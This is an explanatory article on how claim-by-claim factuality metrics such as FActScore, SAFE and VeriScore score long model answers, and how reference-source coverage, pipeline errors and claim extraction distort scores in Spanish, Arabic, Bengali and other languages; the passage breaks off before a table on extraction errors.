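# Scoring the factuality of long answers claim by claim in languages other than English and in medicine, law and science

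## How a long answer is scored claim by claim, and what the method assumes

Claim-by-claim scoring measures how much of a long text written by a language model is true. A program splits the text into short statements, looks each one up in a reference work and reports the share that the reference work supports. Researchers turned to this method because a single verdict of right or wrong doesn't suit long answers. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), the paper that established the method, reported an average of 4.4 pieces of information in each sentence that ChatGPT wrote. About 40% of those sentences mixed supported statements with unsupported ones.

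Researchers developed and tested the method on English biographies, with English Wikipedia as the reference. Others have since applied it to languages such as Arabic and Bengali, and to medicine, law and science. A low score in these settings can mean that the tested model got its facts wrong or that part of the scoring method didn't work properly, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

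### The four steps

The extractor is the model, or the prompt given to a model, that splits an answer into atomic claims, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. In FActScore, a script first splits the answer into sentences. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, then splits each sentence into claims, using worked examples in its prompt. Where to split a sentence is partly a matter of taste, even in English. The people who reviewed InstructGPT's claims split them further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.

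For each claim, a retriever then searches the reference source, the body of text that claims are checked against. FActScore uses a copy of English Wikipedia from 1 April 2023. Its retriever searches only the page about the person the answer describes. The software splits that page into passages of up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the retriever picks the five that best match the claim.

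The judge, usually another language model, reads those passages together with the claim and the question "True or False?" Its answer becomes a label, supported or unsupported. The label records whether the source supports the claim, not whether the claim is true. Min and colleagues chose this deliberately because they consider truthfulness to depend on a source that readers find reliable. One drawback is that claims the source contradicts get the same label as claims it never mentions. A true claim labelled unsupported is a false negative, and a false claim labelled supported is a false positive.

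The last step is an average. For one answer *y*,

f(*y*) = (claims in *y* that the source supports) ÷ (all claims in *y*)

This share, f(*y*), is the answer's factual precision. A model's FActScore is the mean of f(*y*) over the prompts it answered, so refusals don't count. Every claim in an answer has equal weight, so a wrong graduation year lowers the score as much as a false claim about a criminal conviction.

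Suppose a model writes this about an invented botanist: "Ruth Pellworth was a Scottish botanist who grew up in Perth and graduated in 1943. She ran the Kelbrae botanic garden from 1958 to 1974 and discovered a species of moss. Her work still inspires gardeners." The extractor might return eight claims.

| Claim | What her Wikipedia page has | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Pellworth was Scottish | The same | Supported |
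| Pellworth was a botanist | The same | Supported |
| Pellworth grew up in Perth | The same | Supported |
| Pellworth graduated in 1943 | Gives 1934 | Unsupported |
| She ran the Kelbrae botanic garden | The same | Supported |
| She ran the garden from 1958 to 1974 | The same | Supported |
| She discovered a species of moss | Nothing (a museum catalogue records the find) | Unsupported |
| Her work still inspires gardeners | Nothing | Unsupported |

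Five of the eight claims pass, so the answer's factual precision is 62.5%. Of the three that fail, only the graduation year is a demonstrable mistake. The claim about the moss is a false negative, meaning that it is true but failed the check, and the last claim is praise that no reference work could confirm or refute.

Precision on its own also rewards saying little. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, point out that an answer consisting of one correct claim would score 100%, higher than a far longer answer with one mistake. The formula in the 2023 paper doesn't correct for this; Min and colleagues only recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of claims next to the score. According to the copy of the code on uithub, the software they released does correct for it, by multiplying the score of an answer with *n*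 claims by exp(1 − 10/*n*) when *n* is 10 or fewer. The factor is 0.37 for five claims and 0.78 for eight, which lowers the score of Pellworth's biography from 62.5% to 48.7%.

The package's PyPI page, *FActScore*, lists this penalty as on by default, and the program returns the score both with and without it. Two papers can therefore report different quantities as a "FActScore". The difference matters most for models that write very short answers, as some do in languages they handle poorly.

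### How far the automatic score matches people

Min and colleagues paid fact-checkers to label biographies of 183 people written by three systems, so that they could compare the automatic score with human judgments. Their labels gave scores of 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which writes its answers from search results. The paper's main claim, that the automatic score comes within 2 percentage points of these figures, holds if one picks the best judging set-up separately for each system. One set-up was within 0.4 points of the human score for ChatGPT but 9.9 points off for PerplexityAI.

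An average score can also be right when many of the claim labels are wrong, because false positives and false negatives cancel out. In the same tests, ChatGPT was the better judge of individual claims, but it erred towards "supported", so some of its overall scores were too high. A cruder judge that erred in both directions came closer to the true scores. Anything that upsets this balance of errors, such as a less complete reference source, will change the score even if the tested model is as truthful as before.

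Two later experiments indicate how much error the pipeline itself introduces. Chataigner and colleagues ran English Wikipedia summaries through it with English Wikipedia as the source. The scores should all have been 100%, but they typically fell between 90% and 100%. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) replaced the pipeline's commercial models with open ones and rescored ten systems. The new scores correlated with the old at 0.99 and ranked the systems in the same order as the original ChatGPT judge had, but GPT-4's score fell from 73.1% to 50.1% on the same biographies. Rankings on one English task can therefore stay the same even when changing the models shifts every score by several points or more. This doesn't justify comparing a Bengali score with an English one, because the pipeline may behave differently in each language.

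### Web search, recall and verifiable claims

The single Wikipedia page was the first part of FActScore that others replaced. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had three people check 786 claims from English biographies using the whole internet. FActScore agreed with their majority verdict on only 70.0% of the claims. In one miss, the actor Lanny Flaherty's page did not say who directed *The Devil's Advocate*, but the film's own page did. Some of this disagreement arises because FActScore is defined to measure only whether its source supports a claim. Min and colleagues found a smaller problem in their own check, where three of 30 unsupported claims about little-known people turned out to be true according to other pages on the web. That sample was small, however, and included only claims already labelled unsupported.

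SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, uses Google Search as its source. A model rewrites each extracted claim so that it makes sense without the surrounding text, a step known as decontextualisation ("she ran the garden" becomes "Ruth Pellworth ran the Kelbrae botanic garden"). The model then drops claims it classifies as irrelevant to the question and sends up to five search queries for each remaining claim. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, SAFE's verdicts matched the human ones 84.5% of the time.

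SAFE also brought in a score that counts how much an answer says. Call the number of supported claims *S*, the number of all claims *C*, and choose a target *K*, the number of supported claims that a complete answer should contain. Then

precision P = *S* / *C*
recall R = min(*S* / *K*, 1)
F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if *S* = 0

For an answer that falls short of the target, F1@K reduces to 2*S* / (*C* + *K*). If a web search finds the museum catalogue, Pellworth's biography has six supported claims out of eight and its precision rises to 75%. Its F1@K is 12/34, or 35%, with *K* = 26, and 12/19, or 63%, with *K* = 11. These targets are the median claim counts that *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports for biographies and for everyday chat requests, respectively.

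Choosing *K* is therefore a decision about how long an answer should be, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours long outputs. Precision, however, falls as answers get longer. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies, precision fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500, mainly because the model ran out of facts it could state reliably.

VeriScore, the method of Song and colleagues, extracts only verifiable claims, whereas FActScore and SAFE extract everything, including opinions and comparisons. A verifiable claim describes one event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it. VeriScore uses the neighbouring sentences as context during extraction, so it needs no separate decontextualisation step. In the Pellworth example, it leaves out the line about inspiring gardeners. Precision becomes six out of seven, or 86%, and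 F1@K with a target of 26 changes only slightly, to 36%. Three annotators compared claim lists from VeriScore and SAFE in 360 judgements and preferred SAFE's in only 26.

In the same paper, people judged 320 claims against the search results and found 176 of them supported. The search results contradicted nine of the other 144 and were inconclusive on the remaining 135, mostly because they did not mention some part of the claim. This affects how to read any low score, because "unsupported" in a pipeline of this kind mostly means "not found". How often a true claim goes unfound depends on the source and the search.

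Several later methods build on these from 2023 and 2024. BAFE, by Zhao and colleagues, searches the web only when Wikipedia fails to support a claim. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the dozens of model calls VeriScore makes per answer with one. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) checks simple sentences whole and examines the parts separately only in complicated ones.

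### What English biographies make easy

Min and colleagues state three assumptions: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because these come reasonably close to meeting the assumptions. Biographies also make scoring easier in several other ways that are easy to overlook. Their one trial outside biographies used ten questions about research papers on language processing, and the automatic score was 7.4 points higher than the human one.

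One assumption is that the answer is about a single, well-documented subject. The FActScore software takes the exact title of a Wikipedia page as input, searches only that page and names the person in the judge's prompt, so it can handle claims that begin with "she". A question about two interacting drugs, or about a tenant's rights after a sale, has no such page. A person may also have a long page in English and none in the language of the answer.

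Biographical claims also tend to be true or false on their own. "Pellworth grew up in Perth" needs no further condition, whereas a dose may be right only for adults and a legal rule only in one country. In a milder example from general writing, given by Song and colleagues, a sentence says that a championship win solidified a fighter's reputation. Confirming the win and the reputation does not confirm that one solidified the other. Splitting text into claims also works less well in languages other than English. *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* (Vu, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) found that extractors working on Arabic and Bengali sometimes produced claims with no basis in the original sentence.

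English Wikipedia is also a rich source in the same language as the answer. Vu and colleagues call the knowledge source the ceiling of the evaluation, and the sources available in many languages are much more limited. In specialist fields, the problem is often the source's authority more than its size. A doctor or a judge would not accept Wikipedia as the standard, and the texts they would accept can disagree with one another.

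The method also assumes that the reference text is recent enough for the claim being checked. A Wikipedia snapshot from April 2023 is still adequate for checking a graduation year, but not for a statute that parliament has since amended or a treatment that a newer trial has overturned. A small Wikipedia edition may also not yet cover recent events that the English one does.

Finally, the 2023 study could get human labels cheaply. Its fact-checkers were freelancers who had passed a two-hour test, and they didn't need to know anything beforehand about the people in the biographies. Where two fact-checkers labelled the same text, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on which system had written it. Most disagreements came from claims that were open to argument, such as whether Gerhard Fischer, who commercialised the metal detector, counts as an inventor. For Spanish, Arabic and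 Bengali, Vu and colleagues had to hire native speakers. Even with the right page open, a fluent reader may be unable to label a claim about dosage or about whether a precedent still binds.

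## Reference sources that cover less in other languages

The reference source limits how high an answer can score, because a true claim missing from the source counts as unsupported. Better extraction or retrieval can't fix this. Suppose a model writes Ruth Pellworth's biography in Bengali, with the same eight claims as in English. Her Bengali Wikipedia page has only one sentence, which describes her as a Scottish botanist who ran the Kelbrae botanic garden. That sentence supports only three of the claims, so the answer's factual precision drops from 62.5% in English to 37.5% in Bengali, even though the model made the same single mistake in both languages.

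If the source has no errors and the retriever and judge work perfectly, then

score = (share of claims that are true) × (share of true claims that the source contains)

The second factor is the source's coverage. With a coverage of 70%, even a flawless answer scores only 70%.

### The same claims checked against three sources

Vu and colleagues measured coverage by having people check the same claims against different sources. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro to write biographies in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali. These languages represent high, medium and low resource levels, meaning how much text and tooling exists for each. The subjects came from several continents and five levels of popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views.

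The full dataset has 100 biographies per model and language, and two native speakers of each language labelled the claims. In Bengali, 40 of Gemini Pro's 100 biographies were irrelevant, compared with 27 in Spanish. GPT-4 declined 27 requests in Spanish and 3 in Bengali, but 29 of its Bengali texts were irrelevant. The scores cover only the relevant texts, so they leave out many of the worst Bengali answers.

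To compare sources, Vu and colleagues used a smaller set of 32 people per language, divided into four groups by whether they were local or international and popular or unpopular. Local people spoke the language or lived in its region, such as Spain or South America for Spanish. The native speakers labelled the claims using Wikipedia in the language of the biography, English Wikipedia and the whole internet.

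The labels made with the whole internet served as the gold standard. This choice is reasonable but imperfect, because a true claim that appears nowhere online still counts as false, and some web pages are wrong.

Vu and colleagues then ran the automatic pipeline on the same biographies. They used Gemini Pro to judge each claim against eight passages from the person's native-language Wikipedia page. They preferred it to GPT-4 because GPT-4 often relied on its own knowledge instead of the passages.

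### How much of the shortfall comes from the source

Each language's shortfall in the results for Gemini Pro's biographies has two parts. Missing coverage accounts for the drop from the web score to the score that people gave using one Wikipedia page, and errors in the pipeline account for the further drop to the automatic score.

| Gemini Pro's biographies | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
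| People using the web | 82.9% | 69.2% | 82.0% |
| People using one native Wikipedia page | 75.3% | 60.9% | 57.8% |
| Automatic pipeline, eight passages | 63.3% | 56.4% | 43.8% |
| Points lost to source coverage | 7.6 | 8.3 | 24.2 |
| Points lost to pipeline error | 12.0 | 4.5 | 14.0 |
| Total shortfall | 19.6 | 12.8 | 38.2 |

Missing coverage accounts for almost two thirds of the shortfall in Bengali and Arabic, and for about two fifths in Spanish. It also reverses the ranking of Gemini Pro's factuality in Bengali and Arabic. Native speakers using the web scored its Bengali biographies 12.8 points above the Arabic ones, while the automatic pipeline scored them 12.6 points below. The Bengali biographies also scored lower when people used a single Wikipedia page, so the source alone was enough to reverse the order.

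The web scores don't show that Gemini Pro was worse at Arabic, either, because each language had its own list of people and the Arabic list may have been harder. The models also date from early 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The split is more useful for showing how large the measuring error can be.

Some of the pipeline's errors also come from how software prepares the source. Converting Wikipedia pages to plain text drops tables and information boxes, which contain many facts. A Spanish biography correctly named the Australian championships as Margaret Court's first major title, but the judge rejected the claim because that fact appeared only in a table. Vu and colleagues examined 180 cases in which the Gemini judge and the native speakers disagreed, and 32 of them had this cause. The rest involved the retriever, the judge and debatable claims.

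GPT-4's biographies show the same pattern more strongly. People using the web judged 97.5% of its Bengali claims true, more than in Spanish (97.3%) or Arabic (90.5%). When limited to one Bengali Wikipedia page, they could support only 61.2%. The automatic pipeline gave Bengali a score of 53.0%, the lowest of the three languages.

Dividing the one-page score by the web score gives a rough estimate of coverage. This is about 91% in Spanish for both models and 88% to 90% in Arabic, but in Bengali it is only 70% for Gemini Pro and 63% for GPT-4. The measured score is the true score multiplied by coverage, so a more truthful model loses more points when the source covers less.

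A source with little coverage can also hide differences between models in the same language. With the web as the source, GPT-4 beat Gemini Pro by 15.5 points in Bengali. With one Bengali Wikipedia page, its lead shrank to 3.4 points. In Spanish, the lead barely changed, from 14.4 to 13.1 points. GPT-4's Bengali texts may have included more details that the short pages omit, though Vu and colleagues didn't test this. Ranking models within one language is still safer than comparing languages, but limited coverage can affect both.

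Letting people search the whole native-language Wikipedia instead of one page raised Gemini Pro's score by less than 3 points in each language, and GPT-4's Bengali score by less than half a point. Most of the facts missing from the Bengali pages were therefore missing from the whole Bengali edition.

### Three repairs and their side effects

Vu and colleagues tried three ways of giving the judge more reference text. They raised the number of Wikipedia passages from 8 to 20, replaced Wikipedia with Google search results, or added text that GPT-4 generated from memory. The table gives the results for Gemini Pro's biographies. Each cell lists false negatives, then false positives, as percentages of all claims.

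| What the judge reads | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Wikipedia passages | 22.6 / 3.0 | 17.7 / 4.4 | 38.8 / 0.6 |
| 20 Wikipedia passages | 19.3 / 3.4 | 14.6 / 5.4 | 30.2 / 0.7 |
| Google results | 9.1 / 7.7 | 8.5 / 11.5 | 9.8 / 3.4 |
| Wikipedia passages and GPT-4's text | 9.7 / 5.6 | 10.9 / 5.5 | 23.9 / 1.3 |

Giving the judge more passages is the least drastic fix. It lowered false negatives in all three languages and hardly affected false positives, so it is worth doing where the budget allows. But it can't supply information that the page lacks. The average Bengali page has only 12.8 passages, so 20 passages usually cover the whole page, and the judge still wrongly rejected 30.2% of all claims.

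Web search made the largest difference in Bengali, where it raised the score from 43.8% to 75.6%. It also made the languages rank in the same order as when people used the web, with Spanish first, Bengali second and Arabic last. However, it produced more false positives. In Arabic, they outnumbered the false negatives, so the score of 72.3% was higher than the human score of 69.2%.

With web search, the judge accepted 45% of the false Spanish claims, up from about 18% with eight Wikipedia passages. The Spanish score, 81.5%, was still close to the human score of 82.9% because the false claims the judge accepted nearly cancelled out the true claims it rejected. This set-up is therefore poorly suited to finding which claims in an answer are false, as opposed to estimating how many are.

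For the last repair, GPT-4 turned each claim into a question and wrote background information to answer it. The judge read this unchecked text together with the Wikipedia passages. In Spanish and Arabic, the judge labelled more of Gemini Pro's claims correctly with GPT-4's text than with web search. In Bengali, it labelled 74.8% correctly with GPT-4's text and 86.8% with web search, compared with 60.6% with eight Wikipedia passages alone.

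Vu and colleagues conclude that the extra coverage outweighs the risk of false information. That conclusion calls for caution, especially when the same model writes both the answer and the background text, because it may repeat its own mistakes. In GPT-4's Spanish biographies, 2.8% of the claims were false. With GPT-4's text as background, the judge accepted most of these false claims (2.2% of all claims). With eight Wikipedia passages, it accepted fewer of them (0.8% of all claims). These percentages are based on few claims, however.

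Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of a judge when nearly all the claims are true. A judge that labelled every one of GPT-4's Spanish claims "supported" would be right 97.3% of the time, while the best of the three repairs reached 91.9%.

### Local people and the limits of English Wikipedia

Vu and colleagues found that whether English Wikipedia is a better reference than a thinner edition in another language depends on the subject. For popular local figures, people labelled claims more accurately with Spanish or Arabic Wikipedia than with English Wikipedia. English Wikipedia was better than both for unpopular international figures, and better than Arabic Wikipedia for popular international figures.

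In Bengali, English Wikipedia was better for all four groups, including local people. But it was less accurate for local Bengali figures than for international ones, so neither edition covered them well. The 32 people were split into four groups of only about eight each, so small differences between groups may be due to chance.

An English article can also leave out a lot. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment*, built the CLAW-4L dataset from 300 pairs of Wikipedia biographies. Each pair has an English article about a woman and an article about her in French, Chinese or Azerbaijani. A model split both articles into claims written in English, averaging about 31 for the English articles and 89 for the others. Another model then compared the two lists.

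| Claims in the non-English article | Share |
|---|---|
| The English article covers the claim | 13.9% |
| The claim adds detail to something in the English article | 26.2% |
| The claim conflicts with the English article | 11.4% |
| The English article has nothing relevant | 48.6% |

If an answer faithfully repeated one of these non-English articles, the English article would fully support only about one in seven of the answer's claims on average. A claim that adds detail would also fail, such as one that gives the school or year when the English article says only that a woman studied in Paris.

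These numbers describe an extreme case, not Wikipedia in general. Song, Chen and colleagues wanted material for improving English articles, so they ranked candidate article pairs by relative length and favoured those in which the non-English article was richer. The counts also depend on two automatic steps. The model that compared claims did well on 600 test pairs, but the researchers made most of those pairs by editing matching claims, and real pairs may be harder to classify. Even so, the dataset shows that English Wikipedia can be a very incomplete reference on people who are better known elsewhere.

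### Article length and pooled editions

When English Wikipedia has no suitable article, a pipeline might use another edition, or several at once. Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested both options in *Multi-FAct*. They started with 157 people whose English biographies Min and colleagues' fact-checkers had labelled. They translated the available articles about each person from eight other Wikipedia editions into English, used the translations as the reference source, and compared the automatic scores with the scores from the human labels.

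English Wikipedia gave an error close to zero. French, Spanish and German Wikipedia gave fairly small errors, and Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic Wikipedia gave larger ones. The error shrank roughly linearly as articles got longer. This suggests that a short article is a useful warning sign, which a pipeline can check for before scoring.

In a further test, Shafayat and colleagues sampled people from Wikipedia for each language and kept the 100 with the longest articles in that language who also had an English article. The link between length and error held again, but even these articles were much shorter than their English counterparts.

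| Language | Average words in that language's article, after translation | Average words in the English article |
|---|---|---|
| French | 3,617 | 6,570 |
| German | 3,519 | 5,724 |
| Spanish | 3,354 | 6,896 |
| Chinese | 2,879 | 4,938 |
| Arabic | 2,829 | 5,648 |
| Bengali | 2,772 | 5,830 |
| Korean | 1,521 | 5,144 |
| Swahili | 866 | 5,003 |

Pooling articles from several editions worked better than using one edition. Pooling those from the European languages, or from all eight non-English editions, brought the error close to zero. With the Asian-language articles pooled, the error was about 20 percentage points, which was smaller than for any single Asian edition and close to the errors for Spanish, French and German.

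However, the comparison favours English Wikipedia, because the fact-checkers had used it to label the original claims. Another edition could do well only by agreeing with it. If the Korean article correctly supported a fact that the English one lacked, the experiment would have counted this as an error. The results therefore show how closely other editions can reproduce an English-based score, which is not quite the same as how well they can identify true claims. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the pooled European articles may have done well because they overlap with the English ones.

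Pooled editions can also contradict each other, a problem that a single article mostly avoids, and the Multi-FAct experiment had no way of dealing with this. CLAW-4L suggests that such conflicts may be common, since 11.4% of the non-English claims contradicted the English article. Either article could be wrong or out of date, or the comparison could lack context. A judge that reads both versions may accept whichever one matches the answer, which would replace some false negatives with false positives. Pooling also doesn't help when the only article on a person is short.

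### Large editions with little in them

The number of articles in a Wikipedia edition is a poor guide to its coverage. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2026) ran every non-English edition through filters normally used to clean noisy web text. The filters removed text in the wrong script and exact and near-exact copies of articles, cutting 29% of all articles and 12% of all characters.

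Most of the deleted articles were near-copies, such as pages about different places that share a template and differ only in the name and a few numbers. Bots write many of these. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has 6.1 million articles, and the near-copy filter removed 80% of them. The Yorùbá edition lost almost 60% of its articles as exact copies, many of which contained only a word meaning "Reference".

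Typical article length varies just as widely. The median article has 259 words in Spanish and 227 in Bengali, but only 40 in Vietnamese and 10 in Yorùbá. Vu and colleagues class Vietnamese as a high-resource language, so the label doesn't guarantee a good reference source. These medians cover all kinds of articles, and biographies may be longer.

For claim-by-claim scoring, an almost empty reference page can do more harm than a missing one. When a person has no page, the researcher knows the source can't be used for them. But the software runs normally on an almost empty page with the right title, and labels nearly every claim unsupported.

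Tatariya and colleagues also sorted the editions into four quality tiers by how much text survived the filters. Spanish and Bengali are in the top tier and Arabic is in the second, largely because the near-copy filter removed 15% of the Arabic edition. This order doesn't match the coverage estimates from the biographies, where Bengali was far behind the other two. The filters detect copied and misplaced text, so an edition can do well on them and still leave out most of what there is to know about a person.

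None of these filters tests whether an article is true, which is also a question for English Wikipedia. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) compared claims in articles about notable people with the sources those articles cite. About 27% of the claims it examined in the main text had no support in the publicly accessible cited sources, and about 20% of the claims in the opening sections had no support in the rest of the article. An unsupported claim may still be true. But a judge that labels an answer's claim "supported" may have matched it to a Wikipedia sentence that lacks evidence, so some false positives come from the source rather than the judge.

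### Searching in several languages

Web search avoids the limits of any one Wikipedia edition, but its results depend on the language of the query. *PASS-FC* (Zhuang, 2025) describes a fact-checking system that can add up to two languages to a search. It may add a language because the claim concerns a particular country, the speaker or publisher comes from somewhere else, or earlier searches found too little. In the last case, it picks a language with a lot of online text on the topic, such as Spanish or French.

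With its normal settings, the system added languages in only 5% of cases, so the feature made little difference. Zhuang then forced it to search in other languages whenever it began another round of checking. Across five English test sets, average accuracy rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and the system took about 10% longer to run. On a multilingual test set with 100 claims per language, turning the feature off lowered accuracy from 61.9% to 60.5%. Accuracy fell most on Russian claims, from 69% to 62%, but rose on Italian ones, from 48% to 51%. Differences of a few claims per language could easily be chance, so the evidence supports only a small average benefit.

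In one example, searching in a second language found better evidence, but the system didn't reason well about it. The claim was that more than 225,000 people had died of COVID-19 by 30 October 2020. English results gave a US figure of 219,660 for two days earlier, and the system labelled the claim false. A Spanish query then found a CNN report with a US figure of 226,711, and the system correctly changed its verdict to true. But its written reasoning also stated that 222,625 is more than 225,000.

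Search agents, models that plan and run many searches on their own, could in principle choose the right languages without fixed rules. *COCOONBENCH* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with 200 questions whose evidence is spread across languages. One question asks for a town linked to both a church and a person. In the data behind the test, the church has a usable name only in French and the person only in Serbian, so the agent needs both languages to follow the clues.

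The benchmark covers ten models released between April and August 2026. Their average accuracy ranged from 33.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 69.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Zeng and colleagues then traced where the failed searches went wrong, leaving out those they couldn't classify.

| What happened in the failed search | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The agent used only the language of the question, or fell back on English | 5.8% |
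| It switched to an unhelpful language | 22.2% |
| It used some of the necessary languages but not all | 37.8% |
| It used all the necessary languages but didn't find the full chain of evidence | 32.3% |
| It came across strong evidence for the answer but still got it wrong | 1.9% |

Current agents therefore seldom fail because they search only in English. They more often stop too early or choose the wrong language. Asking the question in a language connected to one of the clues cut the share of failed searches that stopped partway through the necessary languages from about 51% to 13.5%, but it roughly doubled the share that went to an unhelpful language, to 34.3%.

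These questions are deliberately hard puzzles, and checking one claim about a named person is usually simpler. The same difficulty can still affect a factuality score when the only evidence for a claim is in a language the pipeline doesn't search. For example, if the fact was reported only in a local newspaper in that language, the judge is not given the report and labels the claim unsupported.

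## Extracting claims from text in other languages

Mistakes in extracting claims can change a score even when the reference source is complete and the judge is always right. Vu and colleagues' comparison of sources didn't measure this effect, because the native speakers and the automatic judge labelled the same claims extracted by GPT-4. If GPT-4 misinterpreted a Bengali sentence, for example, both would have labelled the resulting incorrect claim.

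In every language, an extractor has to produce atomic claims that make sense on their own, keep dates and other details, and add nothing that isn't in the text.

The ban on adding anything limits how far a sentence can be split. "Pellworth worked in Perth and Dundee" divides safely into two claims. "Pellworth worked in Perth or Dundee" does not, because either half would say more than the writer did. Pommeret, Gerald and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Atomic Propositions Help Weak Extractors*, turn this into a rule by measuring the information in a claim as

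I(claim) = −log₂(share of possible situations in which the claim is true)

A split is safe only if each part contains less information than the original. Suppose statements A and B are each true in half of all situations, independently. "A and B" then contains 2 bits of information and A alone contains 1, so an extractor can split it into A and B. "A or B" contains about 0.4 bits, so extracting A alone would add information.

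Sometimes it's unclear whom a pronoun refers to. Song, Chen and colleagues give the example "John met Paul after he won the award". Unless the context shows which man won, they recommend not extracting a confident claim about who won.

### What makes other languages harder

Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers often leave out pronouns that English requires. A Chinese speaker who is asked whether they saw Bill today can answer with little more than the verb for "saw". A Chinese biography of Ruth Pellworth could likewise include the sentence "ran the Kelbrae botanic garden" with no subject. The extractor would have to detect that the subject is missing and identify who it is.

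Li, Chen and He (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?*, tested seven models on 172 Chinese documents with 3,607 omitted pronouns. DeepSeek-R1 was the best at finding them, with an F1 score of only 37.6 out of 100. When the researchers marked an omitted pronoun and asked what it referred to, the models answered correctly 25% to 32% of the time. Six of the seven also tended to treat every omitted pronoun as referring to someone or something specific. An extractor that did this could turn a general rule, such as one about taking off shoes, into a claim about a particular person.

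These results probably exaggerate the problem for biographies. The documents included telephone calls and broadcast conversations, and *A Survey on Zero Pronoun Translation* (2023) reports that Chinese dialogue drops 26% of pronouns, compared with only 7% in news agency text. The tests also didn't cover the strongest models of 2026.

Sentence boundaries also cause trouble, because FActScore's script splits the answer into sentences before extracting claims. In the Arabic collection behind *Arabic Sentence Segmentation Across Genres and Punctuation Conditions* (2026), 39% of sentence boundaries have no sentence-final punctuation, and a comma may or may not mark a boundary. The share varies by genre, and Wikipedia text mostly marks boundaries with punctuation, so a model's Arabic biographies may be easier to split than the overall figure suggests.

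Thai and Lao have no sentence-ending punctuation. *Multilingual Open Text Release 1* (2022), a news collection in 44 languages, used a special tool for Thai and left out sentence breaks for some languages because the project had no reliable way to add them. *Where's the Point?* (2023) explains that rule-based splitters take a lot of manual work for each language and usually look for boundaries only at punctuation marks. Neural splitters avoid that restriction. Song, Chen and colleagues used one for their biographies but still considered sentence counts too unstable across languages for precise comparisons.

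Extraction prompts also depend on worked examples, which are scarce in many languages. In *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak*, Makaiová, Fajčík and Jarolím (2025) started with English prompts and translated them into Czech. They tested commercial models on 60 reader comments from news sites. One of them had extracted the claims by hand, about two per comment. GPT-4.1 returned 1.65 claims too many on average. Telling it the correct number raised the similarity between its claims and the human ones from 43.4 to 64.6 out of 100.

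Annotators also disagreed about how many claims to extract. On another 120 comments, with about three claims each, two annotators' lists differed in length by about two claims on average. The task was to extract only claims worth checking, so some of this disagreement was about importance. The study had no English comparison, so it can't separate the difficulty of Czech from the difficulty of the task.

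In Czech, a small change in a word's form can also reverse a claim. "Jan chodí do práce" means that Jan goes to work, and "Jan nechodí do práce" means that he doesn't. Makaiová and colleagues warn that software for comparing meanings is likely to rate the two sentences as very similar. A researcher who uses such software to test an extractor could therefore fail to notice that the extractor dropped a negation.

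### Early error counts in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali

Vu and colleagues counted extraction errors in sentences from their model-written biographies. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with Gemma, a small open model from Google that they had trained for the task. They chose these models after a pilot on ten translated sentences, in which some open models failed completely. Aya returned the original sentence, and BLOOMZ returned nothing.

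In the table, "not split" means that a claim contained several pieces of information. "Ungrounded" means that the extractor changed the sentence's meaning, and "missing" means that it left out something important. The remaining errors were duplicates, fragments too vague to check and faulty grammar.

| Language and extractor | Not split | Ungrounded | Missing | Other | Errors per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
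| Spanish, GPT-3.5 | 24 | 0 | 14 | 10 | 0.25 |
| Spanish, trained Gemma | 35 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Spanish, GPT-4 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 0.08 |
| Arabic, GPT-3.5 | 22 | 10 | 13 | 6 | 0.28 |
| Arabic, trained Gemma | 20 | 10 | 14 | 2 | 0.26 |
| Arabic, GPT-4 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 0.09 |
| Bengali, GPT-3.5 | 36 | 19 | 24 | 23 | 0.58 |
| Bengali, trained Gemma | 22 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 0.22 |
| Bengali, GPT-4 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.14 |

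GPT-3.5 made more than twice as many errors per sentence in Bengali as in Spanish. GPT-4 also made more errors in Bengali (24, compared with 15 in Spanish), but still only about one for every seven sentences. Each language had fewer than 200 sentences, so GPT-4's increase is weak evidence for a general rule. All three extractors are now old, so the kinds of error in the table are more useful than the rates.

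Ungrounded claims appeared only in Arabic and Bengali. Min and colleagues had not checked for them in English.

Machine translation is one way to address the shortage of training examples. Vu and colleagues trained Gemma on 42,000 pairs of sentences and claims derived from machine translations of the English FActScore data. In Bengali, the trained model made far fewer errors than GPT-3.5, including 5 ungrounded claims compared with 19. In Arabic, the two models made the same number of ungrounded claims.

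Pommeret and colleagues later trained a much smaller extractor on claims that a larger model had written from Wikipedia text in six European languages. They told the larger model to avoid pronouns and use the full name in every claim. The small model's claims included 77% of the labelled names and terms from the French text, 79% from the Spanish, 87% from the English and 88% from the Portuguese. These figures count only matching strings, so a reworded name could count as lost, but they suggest that small extractors leave out a good deal even in well-resourced languages.

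### How extraction errors change the score

The correct list for Pellworth's English biography has eight claims, five of them supported. The next table shows the effect of one extraction error at a time, assuming that the judge makes no mistakes and that Pellworth's Wikipedia page doesn't give her birthplace.

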